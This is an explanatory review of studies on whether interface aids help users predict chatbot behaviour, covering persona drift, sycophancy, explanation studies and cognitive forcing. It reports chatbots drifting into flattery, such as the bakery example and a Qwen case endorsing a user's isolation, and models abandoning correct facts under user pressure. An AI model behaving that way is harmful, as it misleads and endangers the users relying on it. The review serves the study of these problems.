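# Whether interface aids help people predict how an AI chatbot will behave over a conversation

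## What it means to predict a chatbot's behaviour over a conversation

A chatbot's manner can change over a long conversation, and users are poor at foreseeing how. Researchers have proposed two kinds of help. One is a display beside the chat that charts traits of the underlying language model, such as empathy or toxicity, and in some versions updates during the conversation. The other is the cognitive forcing function, a step in the interface that interrupts quick judgement and makes the user think before going on. Whether either one helps people predict a chatbot's behaviour depends a lot on what "predict" means, because researchers have used the word for abilities that are barely related.

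In an invented example, a woman tells a companion chatbot to "Be warm and supportive" and describes her plan to leave her job and open a bakery. At first the chatbot sympathises, then asks how many months of rent she has saved. She dislikes the question and pushes back. An hour later, the chatbot has stopped asking such questions and calls every version of her plan brave and inspired. No single reply would have surprised her, but the chatbot has gradually become sycophantic, which means it agrees with or flatters her at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

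### What the user sees

The woman sees her own messages and the replies. One message and its reply make a turn. Before the first turn, the model has already received a system prompt, which is instructions that set its role and manner. On most commercial chatbots, the company writes the system prompt and the user never reads it. On companion platforms, users often write their own, as she did. Character.AI, one such platform, has reported more than 20 million monthly users and over 2.7 million personalised chatbots (cited in Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, *Neural Transparency*, 2025).

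The system prompt is text at the top of the conversation and has no special control over the model. For each reply, the model processes the whole record again, from the system prompt to the newest message, and continues it. The model's parameters stay the same all evening. Only the record changes, and as it grows, the woman's one line of instruction makes up a smaller part of it.

These instructions and the model's training produce a persona, a recognisable character with a tone and a set of traits. A short prompt specifies little of that character. Karny and colleagues warn that even a harmless-seeming instruction such as "be supportive" might produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea.

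As a chatbot's network turns a conversation into a reply, it computes internal numbers called activations. An ordinary chat window doesn't show them. Researchers can find directions in these numbers that are associated with particular traits, and the trait displays draw on that technique.

### Four abilities under one word

The most literal kind of prediction is about the next reply. For example, the woman might predict how the companion will answer if she types "I've handed in my notice". Researchers who study explanations of AI use the term "simulatability" for how well a person can do this. Her prediction is easy to check, because she can send the message and read the reply. But a chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so in a fair test she would have to predict only the kind of reply.

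Anticipation is broader because it covers many replies that the chatbot has not yet written. Before the chat begins, the user reads the system prompt and estimates how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbot will be. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), people made these estimates on scales from −10 to +10, each running between two opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest. An estimate may be accurate for the second turn but wrong by the twentieth.

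The same researchers asked for the same ratings again after the chat, and call this evaluation. The conversation is over by then, so this isn't strictly prediction. It still matters, because someone who can't tell that her companion has started flattering her has little reason to handle it differently tomorrow. But the correct rating depends on which part of the conversation is being rated. The companion was fairly candid at the start and not at all at the end, so its average over the evening doesn't describe either part accurately.

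Another part of predicting a chatbot is knowing how far to trust one's own judgement. Karny and colleagues had participants rate their ability to predict the model on a seven-point scale. This rating means little on its own. If the woman's estimates are bad, becoming less confident in them is some progress, even though she predicts no better than before.

A person can easily have one of these abilities without another. By the tenth turn the woman may correctly predict that every reply will praise her plan and still not call the companion sycophantic, because she thinks the plan deserves praise. If she sees a chart that reads "sycophancy: high", she can give an accurate rating by copying it, without being any better at predicting the companion's next reply. So a gain on one of the four is weak evidence for a gain on another. There is room for improvement, since Karny and colleagues found in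 a 2025 study that people misjudged eleven of fifteen traits.

### How chatbots drift

Drift is a change in the model's traits over the turns of a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. At each round (one message from each side, which this report calls a turn), they swapped in a probe question whose answer a short program could check. If the prompt was "Always reply in French", the program estimated whether the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, the model LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less within eight rounds and began to adopt its partner's instructions.

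Li and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. A transformer, the kind of network behind these chatbots, gives different weights to different parts of the earlier text, and this weighting is called attention. In a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the system prompt held roughly steady within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The team offers this "attention decay" as a hypothesis, since they observed only that the two declines occurred together.

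In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in four models newer than LLaMA 2, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, which the paper counts as 28 turns and this report counts as 14. After every four messages, four language models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

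Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the last, a drop that is hard to attribute to noise. Repeating the full persona description during the chat slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a generic reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. A second model that watched the conversation and wrote a new correction for whatever behaviour had slipped slowed it by 87 percent. None of these interventions stopped the decline entirely. The friend and the judges were all language models, so it is unclear how much of the decline a human listener would notice. Some of it may also have come from changes in topic, because the friend's later messages did not mention the student's assigned character again.

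In the bakery case, nobody instructed the companion to ask about rent. That question came from the model's default character, the helpful assistant that developers train into it, and the model can drift from this character too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations when it answered as itself with its activations when it played many other roles, drawn from a list of 275. They used the difference as a direction along which to measure the model's distance from its default. They then had other AI systems play the user in conversations with three open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect), with 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long.

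The models stayed close to their default character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This held for all three models and all three simulated users. Bounded tasks and practical how-to questions kept a model close to its default, while emotional disclosure and pressure to reflect on its own workings moved it away.

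Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect), but barely predicted the size of the shift from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). This is somewhat hopeful for anyone who wants to help users, because if drift follows what the woman writes, she could in principle learn which of her messages move the companion. If drift depended mainly on the number of turns, she could do little except keep her chats short. However, Lu and colleagues note that what a user writes next also depends on the conversation so far.

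One of their case studies resembles the bakery example. A simulated user confided in the model Qwen 3 32B and gradually withdrew from other people. The replies were sympathetic at first, then endorsed a plan to live off-grid, and finally promised permanent companionship without suggesting that the user talk to anyone else. This is a single conversation that the researchers chose to show. In a separate test, distance from the default correlated only moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52), and some of the personas far from the default were harmless. None of the three models was a frontier system, and Lu and colleagues say that a study with human users would help to confirm the effect.

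The evidence on sycophancy is more direct. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models grew steadily more likely to adopt the user's side of a debate over ten turns of persistent rebuttals. In a second set of conversations, their answers came to favour what the user wanted at that moment over the user's own long-term goal, which is almost exactly the woman's situation. Rebuttals full of personal language and experience worked best. The effect may also persist from one day to the next. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of context from 38 real users and found that overly affirmative answers tended to increase. With a stored profile of the user, the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45 percent.

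The model seems to partly determine where a drifting conversation ends up. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between language models on controversial topics. When copies of one model debated each other, their replies settled into a pattern characteristic of that model, called an attractor, largely regardless of topic. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Partners of Claude Haiku picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 were among the models that drew the most flattery from their partners. No humans took part, and a person presumably pushes back in ways a model doesn't. Still, the result suggests that the woman's one-line prompt could lead to different conversations on different models, and that she couldn't tell from the prompt which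 one she would get.

Drift is also far from universal. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of voice assistants in older adults' care, drift meant departures from the assistant's function, boundaries or procedure, not changes in its traits. It appeared in 160 of 449 sessions. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3 percent of the assistant's replies in the first tenth of the conversation to 38 percent about two thirds of the way through, while in social sessions it never passed 11 percent. If trait drift is similarly uneven, a user who learns to expect it in every conversation will often be wrong.

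### Why reading the replies may not be enough

The woman may need an aid even though the flattery is visible on her screen. Karny and colleagues argue that people miss drift because it builds up gradually, and because a change that leaves the tone of the replies intact gives them no cue. This is an argument rather than a finding, but some evidence is consistent with it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with both a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They weren't told whether to expect a difference, and 12 reported none. One participant explained that a person stuck in their own head follows the same path and doesn't notice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7 percent of people who had used a sycophantic AI described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 percent of those who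 had used a non-sycophantic one. The difference was not significant, and the count leaves out people who thought this but didn't write it down.

Readers may also notice a difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas: an objective one that put accuracy above agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. A baseline version had no persona instructions. All four versions scored about the same on plain knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with 81.9 percent of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic persona with 8.7 percent.

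Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective persona also scored below all three others on satisfaction, but on trust it scored significantly below only the baseline (3.73 against 4.26). The sycophantic personas, including one that gave way on nearly every fact under pressure, did not differ detectably from the baseline on any of these ratings.

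The ratings don't show that people cannot detect sycophancy, because nobody asked these participants how sycophantic their assistant was. They may have recognised an agreeable partner and enjoyed it. Naveed and Fain point out that their prompts changed tone along with agreement, so participants may have rated the objective persona lower because of how it disagreed. The researchers also measured accuracy on factual questions but collected the ratings in discussions of opinion. The ratings do undermine the use of one's own satisfaction as a warning signal. If the woman judges her companion by how respectful and pleasant it feels, she probably won't see the hour in which it stopped asking about rent as a decline. However, the participants' discussions averaged fewer than four turns, and each person met one fixed persona throughout, so how such ratings change when a single companion changes over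 an evening remains untested.

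## 2017 to 2026: whether explanations help people predict a model

Years before the first experiments with trait displays, researchers were testing a simpler aid, an explanation of the model's output. The explanation might be a list of the words that most influenced the output, or a paragraph in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. These experiments didn't involve long conversations, but the researchers worked out how to measure whether an aid improves prediction. Their results were often disappointing.

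### Two tasks and a subtraction

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out how the input would have to change to produce a different one. Later researchers reversed the second task by changing the input themselves and asking people to predict the model's new output.

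In the bakery example, forward simulation would mean predicting the companion's reply to "I've handed in my notice". Counterfactual simulation would mean reading that reply and then predicting the reply to "I might hand in my notice next year".

A high score on either task doesn't show that the explanation helped. If a model is usually right, anyone who knows the right answers can predict it fairly well without an explanation. Researchers therefore need a score without the aid for comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a clean version of the procedure. In the first phase, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. In the second phase, the predictor sees all of this again plus an explanation of the original answer. The benefit is then

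benefit = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Someone who correctly predicts 60 of 100 answers without explanations and 70 with them has gained 10 percentage points. The gain is negative if the explanations mislead the person.

### The early tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, argued that no earlier study had isolated this benefit. In three of those studies, including one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) on models that answer questions about images, people read an explanation for an example and predicted the model's output for that same example. Such an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, a popular method, approximates the model near a given input with a simple weighted sum of features, and its printout includes the model's predicted probability. People can score well by copying that number, as they can with a trait chart.

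To prevent copying, Hase and Bansal explained one set of examples and tested people on another, or on altered versions of the explained ones. They also balanced the test items between the model's correct and incorrect outputs, so that knowing the right answer did not help. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave more than 2,100 responses. They predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or classified personal records by whether the person earned over $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs on the test items, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then repeated the predictions.

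Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation with the baseline, pooling the data once by type of input and once by type of test. Two of the twenty comparisons were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20. A method that shows the most similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by between 1 and 18 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons at the usual threshold, so these two results deserve some doubt. The intervals are also wide, so some of the other methods may have had moderate benefits that the study couldn't detect.

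Participants' ratings of an explanation's quality didn't predict how much it helped them predict the model's output on altered inputs. They gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several methods that didn't clearly improve their predictions.

Language models made explanations far more readable because they can justify their answers in fluent prose. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from that prose. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would conclude that it would also say penguins can fly. The researchers collected many questions like the one about penguins, kept those to which the explanation implied an answer, and measured how often the model gave that answer, a share they call "precision".

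On yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, precision was between 77 and 84 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. The measure seems to pick up real differences between explanations, since precision fell from 83 to 38 percent when the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen.

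Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.01 to 0.02). Noisy ratings can't fully account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. So a model trained to give explanations that people like won't necessarily give ones that help them predict it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities, and warns that an explanation that misrepresents the model's process may give users unjustified confidence.

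However, Chen and colleagues did not test readers without explanations. Their readers may have been able to guess most of the answers anyway, so precision doesn't measure how much the explanations helped.

### Hong and Roth's test with GPT-4

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made that comparison. They recruited 28 student volunteers with good English, most of whom used language models often. Each trial showed a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer to it, and a follow-up question. The volunteers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, and wrote a sentence or two about why. They had to guess even when they had no idea. In the second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

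One of the original questions was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, explaining that Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose, and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up was whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. It is hard to tell from the explanation how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, because the Oscars' shape and weight no longer count against them but their purpose still might.

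Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of them freely, and the other four altered the original question in a specific way. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with 100 questions evaluated for each type.

| How the follow-up was made | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
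| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| An assumption reversed ("If the Oscars were modified...") | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Background facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| Key term replaced by a synonym or broader term | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Quantifier made stronger or weaker ("all" to "some") | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| All types | 0.614 | 0.634 | +0.020 |

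Overall, explanations added about 15 correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth give no significance test for this gain and acknowledge that their sample is too small to detect small effects reliably. The type of question mattered far more than the explanation. When the follow-up question was a slight variation on the original, participants did well by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, they did worse than a coin toss in both phases.

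Confidence, meanwhile, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on Hong and Roth's five-point scale, from just above "moderately confident" to between "confident" and "very confident", although participants still got more than a third of the questions wrong. Confidence ratings can't be compared directly with percentages of correct answers, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident participants became. Still, two extra correct answers per hundred don't seem enough to justify such a change. Both the rise in confidence and the small gain in accuracy may have come partly from seeing the questions a second time, since the phase with explanations always came last.

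Judging by the participants' written reasons, explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, and helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they misled people. One participant noticed that GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this comment to illustrate how a plausible detail can turn a correct guess into an incorrect one. The net gain of 15 therefore includes changes in both directions.

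Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models acting as judges, which gained far more from explanations than people did. Averaged over all conditions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to choose yes or no and would be right about half the time by chance.

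With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and follow-ups written by GPT-4, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.807. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, and most of the gain came from the judge answering 91 percent of the questions instead of 57 percent. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy rose only from 0.843 to 0.882. If it had tossed a coin for the rest, its gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. The stronger judge's gain in that condition would similarly fall from 15 points to about 7. Both adjusted gains are still well above the single point that people gained on follow-ups of this type, so explanations may help language models more than people. Some other entries in the same tables are impossible, such as an accuracy of 0.727 for a judge that answered only 0.698 of the questions, so the averages should be read with some caution.

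Language models were also poor substitutes for the human participants. On questions with only two possible answers, the judges' guesses matched people's guesses about 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with a person about as much as two people agreed with each other, but they had asked only what an explanation logically implies.

In the body of their paper, Hong and Roth describe the human gains from explanations as "modest and uneven". This fits their table, where human simulation accuracy did not change for one of the seven types and fell slightly for another. Their abstract overstates the human result when it says that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans".

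### What people think a model knows

Predicting whether a model's answer is correct is a different skill from predicting what the answer will be, and it may matter more to someone about to act on the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge whether answers are correct. In the main experiments, 301 people each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

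The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they read from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers and which ordinary users never see. They scored both people and models in two ways. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If people give 90 percent to a group of answers and only 60 percent are right, that group's error is 0.30 before weighting. (The trait studies instead use "calibration error" to mean the distance between a user's trait ratings and the model's trait scores.) The other measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

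With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on this second measure, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was 0.264, against 0.104 for the model's internal confidence. For GPT-4o the gap was small, at 0.165 against 0.141. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error was overconfidence. The researchers had picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, which made GPT-4o in particular look less reliable than usual. It got 63 percent of them right, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample. Some people may have overestimated it because it is usually more accurate.

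Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates closely followed the stated certainty. The estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, and the analysis favoured no difference between the two.

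In that experiment, the stated certainty had no connection to the model's actual confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, the researchers analyzed only the trials where they did so by chance. In those trials, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. This is a simulation, and the researchers chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" to give the best scores on the same data. Still, for GPT-3.5 the result held on average across all the cut-offs they tried. However, matched wording didn't make participants more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model.

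### From single answers to a conversation

The finding most likely to carry over to chat aids is that confidence can rise much more than accuracy. Hong and Roth found this with explanations, and Steyvers and colleagues found it with length alone. A designer who only asked users whether they understood the model would have counted both as successes. If the woman with the bakery plan asked her companion why it called the plan brave, it would probably give a warm and detailed answer. This evidence suggests that the answer could make her much surer that she understands the companion while hardly improving her next prediction of its behavior.

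The matched wording probably worked because it showed people how confident the model was internally, which explanations in the model's usual style mostly left out. This offers some hope for trait displays, which also show users internal numbers. But whether an answer is correct is a simpler matter than whether a companion is sycophantic, and the probability of an answer is a more direct measurement than a trait score.

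The tasks in these studies carry over less well to chatbots. Every prediction concerned a single output that a researcher could mark right or wrong, but a chatbot's replies vary too much in wording for that. To get around this, Chen and colleagues suggest showing people the model's real output among invented ones and asking them to pick it out. In a test of drift, the invented replies could be ones that a more candid or more flattering companion would have written.

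That would still cover only one reply at a time. Predicting a trait over many turns also means allowing for messages the user hasn't written yet, each of which changes the conditions for the next reply. In Hong and Roth's study, people did worst when the follow-up reversed a condition behind the original answer, and the explanation of that answer helped them only a little.

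## Cognitive forcing functions: from medicine to AI advice

One possible reason explanations did so little to improve people's predictions is that people hardly engage with their content. A cognitive forcing function makes users do something before they continue, such as wait, answer a question or commit to their own view, without changing the explanation itself. Researchers have tested these steps mostly on people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice.

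### From the clinic to the screen

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine, where doctors often make diagnostic errors despite having the necessary knowledge, because bias or faulty reasoning keeps them from putting it together. Drawing on Pat Croskerry's 2003 work on "cognitive forcing strategies" for clinical decisions, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) distinguishes forcing functions from training. Training teaches doctors about common errors through courses and simulations, and they have to remember the lessons later, whereas a forcing function takes effect while they are making the decision. Examples include checklists of points a doctor might skip, diagnostic time-outs that make her pause before settling on an answer, and a requirement to rule out an alternative. The paper cites studies in which such measures improved diagnostic accuracy more than training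 did.

One explanation for why a forced step might help with AI advice comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes two ways of thinking. Fast, automatic thinking uses rules of thumb and works well for most everyday decisions. Slow, deliberate thinking takes effort, so people use it sparingly. Someone who receives dozens of suggestions from an AI is therefore unlikely to examine each one. She soon forms a general impression, perhaps that the AI is usually right, and accepts its suggestions on that basis. Explanations may strengthen this impression, because people can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The result is overreliance, or accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. A forced step is meant to interrupt this habit and get the person to compare the advice with the facts.

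Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues offer a different account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They suggest that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, and that a forcing function changes the effort involved. A user who has to do some of the work anyway saves less effort by accepting the advice unread. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but under the second, making the advice easier to check should also help.

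A forced step also adds no information. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even when an interface delays the AI's recommendation, the explanation covers only the option the AI prefers. The user has to think of the other options and weigh them unaided. A doctor who pauses can draw on years of experience to do this, but many people who ask an AI for advice don't have that experience.

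### One meal, four forced steps

Buçinca and colleagues gave participants a task that needs no expertise. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Suppose the meal is chicken, rice and broccoli. The rice should be replaced, but the AI fails to recognise it, lists only chicken and broccoli, and suggests replacing the broccoli. It proposes four substitutes and gives the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour for each. Anyone who compares the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph can see the mistake.

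In Buçinca and colleagues' "update" design, the user chooses the rice and a replacement before she sees the AI's suggestion, which she may adopt or ignore. Because the suggestion differs from her answer, she has a reason to look at the AI's list, where she may notice that the rice is missing. In the "wait" design, she sees a message for 30 seconds that the AI is processing the image. During that time she can only look at the plate, and may well form her own idea. In the "on demand" design, the suggestion stays hidden until she clicks a button. The researchers considered this a light form of forcing. They expected people to pay more attention to advice they had requested, and earlier work had suggested that people may resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their first idea.

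A fourth option is to make the user state a reason before she accepts the suggestion. In trying to explain why the broccoli should go, she might discover that she has no good answer. She might also meet the requirement by copying the AI's figure for the carbohydrate reduction, without checking the photograph. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this version, although a later paper credits them with asking users why the AI might be wrong.

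### What Buçinca and colleagues found

The researchers recruited American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed data from 199 of them. They simulated the AI so that they could control when it failed, and it recognised the main source of carbohydrates in 75 percent of the meals. Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different interface in each block. The first meal in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

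The study compared the three forcing designs with a condition with no AI and two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation at once. One of the ordinary designs also stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. Participants chose from about ten ingredients to remove and about ten to add, so guessing would have produced the right ingredient about 10 percent of the time and the best possible swap about 1 percent of the time. The table gives the results.

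| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

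Nearly half the answers were right without any AI, but only 8 percent were right when a wrong AI suggestion appeared at once. The forced steps recovered a little under half of that loss. They also reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient, from 64 to 48 percent. People followed the AI's complete swap 26 percent of the time instead of 30, but that reduction was not significant. So forcing reduced overreliance for the choice of ingredient, but this remains unproven for the complete swap, although people did make the best swap more often with a forced step.

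Across all meals, forcing made no detectable difference to the quality of decisions. The AI was right three times out of four, so people who resisted its errors must have done worse when it was right. Calculating from the table, people found the ingredient in those cases about 67 percent of the time with a forced step and about 72 percent without one. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that difference, and it may be noise. But forcing may have led people to examine all advice more closely and sometimes reject good advice. In every condition, people did worse than the AI would have done alone.

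The three forcing designs (an answer in advance, a delay and a button) did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, participants rated the system as more complex with a forced step (2.95 against 2.64). They also gave it slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use it often, but neither difference was significant, and they found the task no harder. The evidence for the trade-off is largely correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, which could partly be because trusting people follow advice more often under any design. Still, a designer who chose between these interfaces by user preference would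 have some reason to avoid the forcing designs.

### Who benefits from being made to think

The researchers suspected that forced steps would mostly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists call this enjoyment "need for cognition" and treat it as a stable personality trait. The researchers measured it with four questions and split participants into two groups at the median score.

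Overall, people in the upper half made the best swap 44 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent in the lower half. When the AI was wrong, a forced step raised the upper half's rate from 2 to 11 percent. The lower half's rate went from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing could widen the gap between people who already do well and those who do not.

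The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Both halves improved significantly at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, the upper half by 21 points and the lower half by 17. The researchers compared each half with its own baseline but did not report a test of whether the two gains differed. Two similar effects can easily produce a significant gain in one group and a non-significant one in the other.

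With forced steps, people in the upper half trusted the AI less and liked the system less, while ratings in the lower half did not change significantly. If this pattern is real, the people who gain most from the forced steps are also the most annoyed by them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adapting the steps to the person, and using the strictest ones only where they are likely to improve the final decision.

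### Harder decisions and partial answers

Later studies applied cognitive forcing to other kinds of decision, with mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, tested partial explanations, meant to engage people by making them fill in the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different weights. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

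According to the summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*, people followed wrong answers less often with a partial explanation than with none, and least often with a full explanation. This is some evidence against the idea that effort itself protects people, since the full explanation demanded less effort than the partial one. It fits better with the idea that explanations help by making answers easier to check. With a full explanation, people can probably check a route or a correction faster than they could work it out themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues similarly report that, in the five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (731 participants in total), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently.

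Evidence from psychiatry is less encouraging. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, an article on decision support in depression care, had noted that no one had explored how forcing might affect psychiatric decisions. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question with 373 participants, who judged the risk of violence with an AI's help. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of three forcing interventions reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, especially among participants low in need for cognition. This is in the same direction as Buçinca and colleagues' finding about personality.

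The kind of decision may explain part of the failure. In the meal task, participants who looked again could see the rice. People predicting whether a patient will become violent have no comparable fact to find, and thinking longer may just give them more reasons to agree with the AI.

### Forced questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks, which are closer to how people now use chatbots. Before producing a long text, an AI tool may show a plan of the steps it will follow. The plan should help users catch a misunderstanding early, but they can accept it without checking as easily as any other output.

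The 214 participants each reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written in advance for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through the forced step, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted participants as overreliant if they accepted a faulty plan or draft in their feedback.

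The experiment compared two questions that participants had to answer. In "Assumptions", participants picked a step of the plan and said what the AI might have assumed in choosing it. In "WhatIf", they named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked a "Proceed" button.

Overreliance was lowest with Assumptions and highest with WhatIf, a significant difference. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that Assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but neither question differed significantly from the "Proceed" button. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether Assumptions reduced overreliance, WhatIf increased it, or both. Asking both questions had no clear benefit, though participants rated that version the most helpful.

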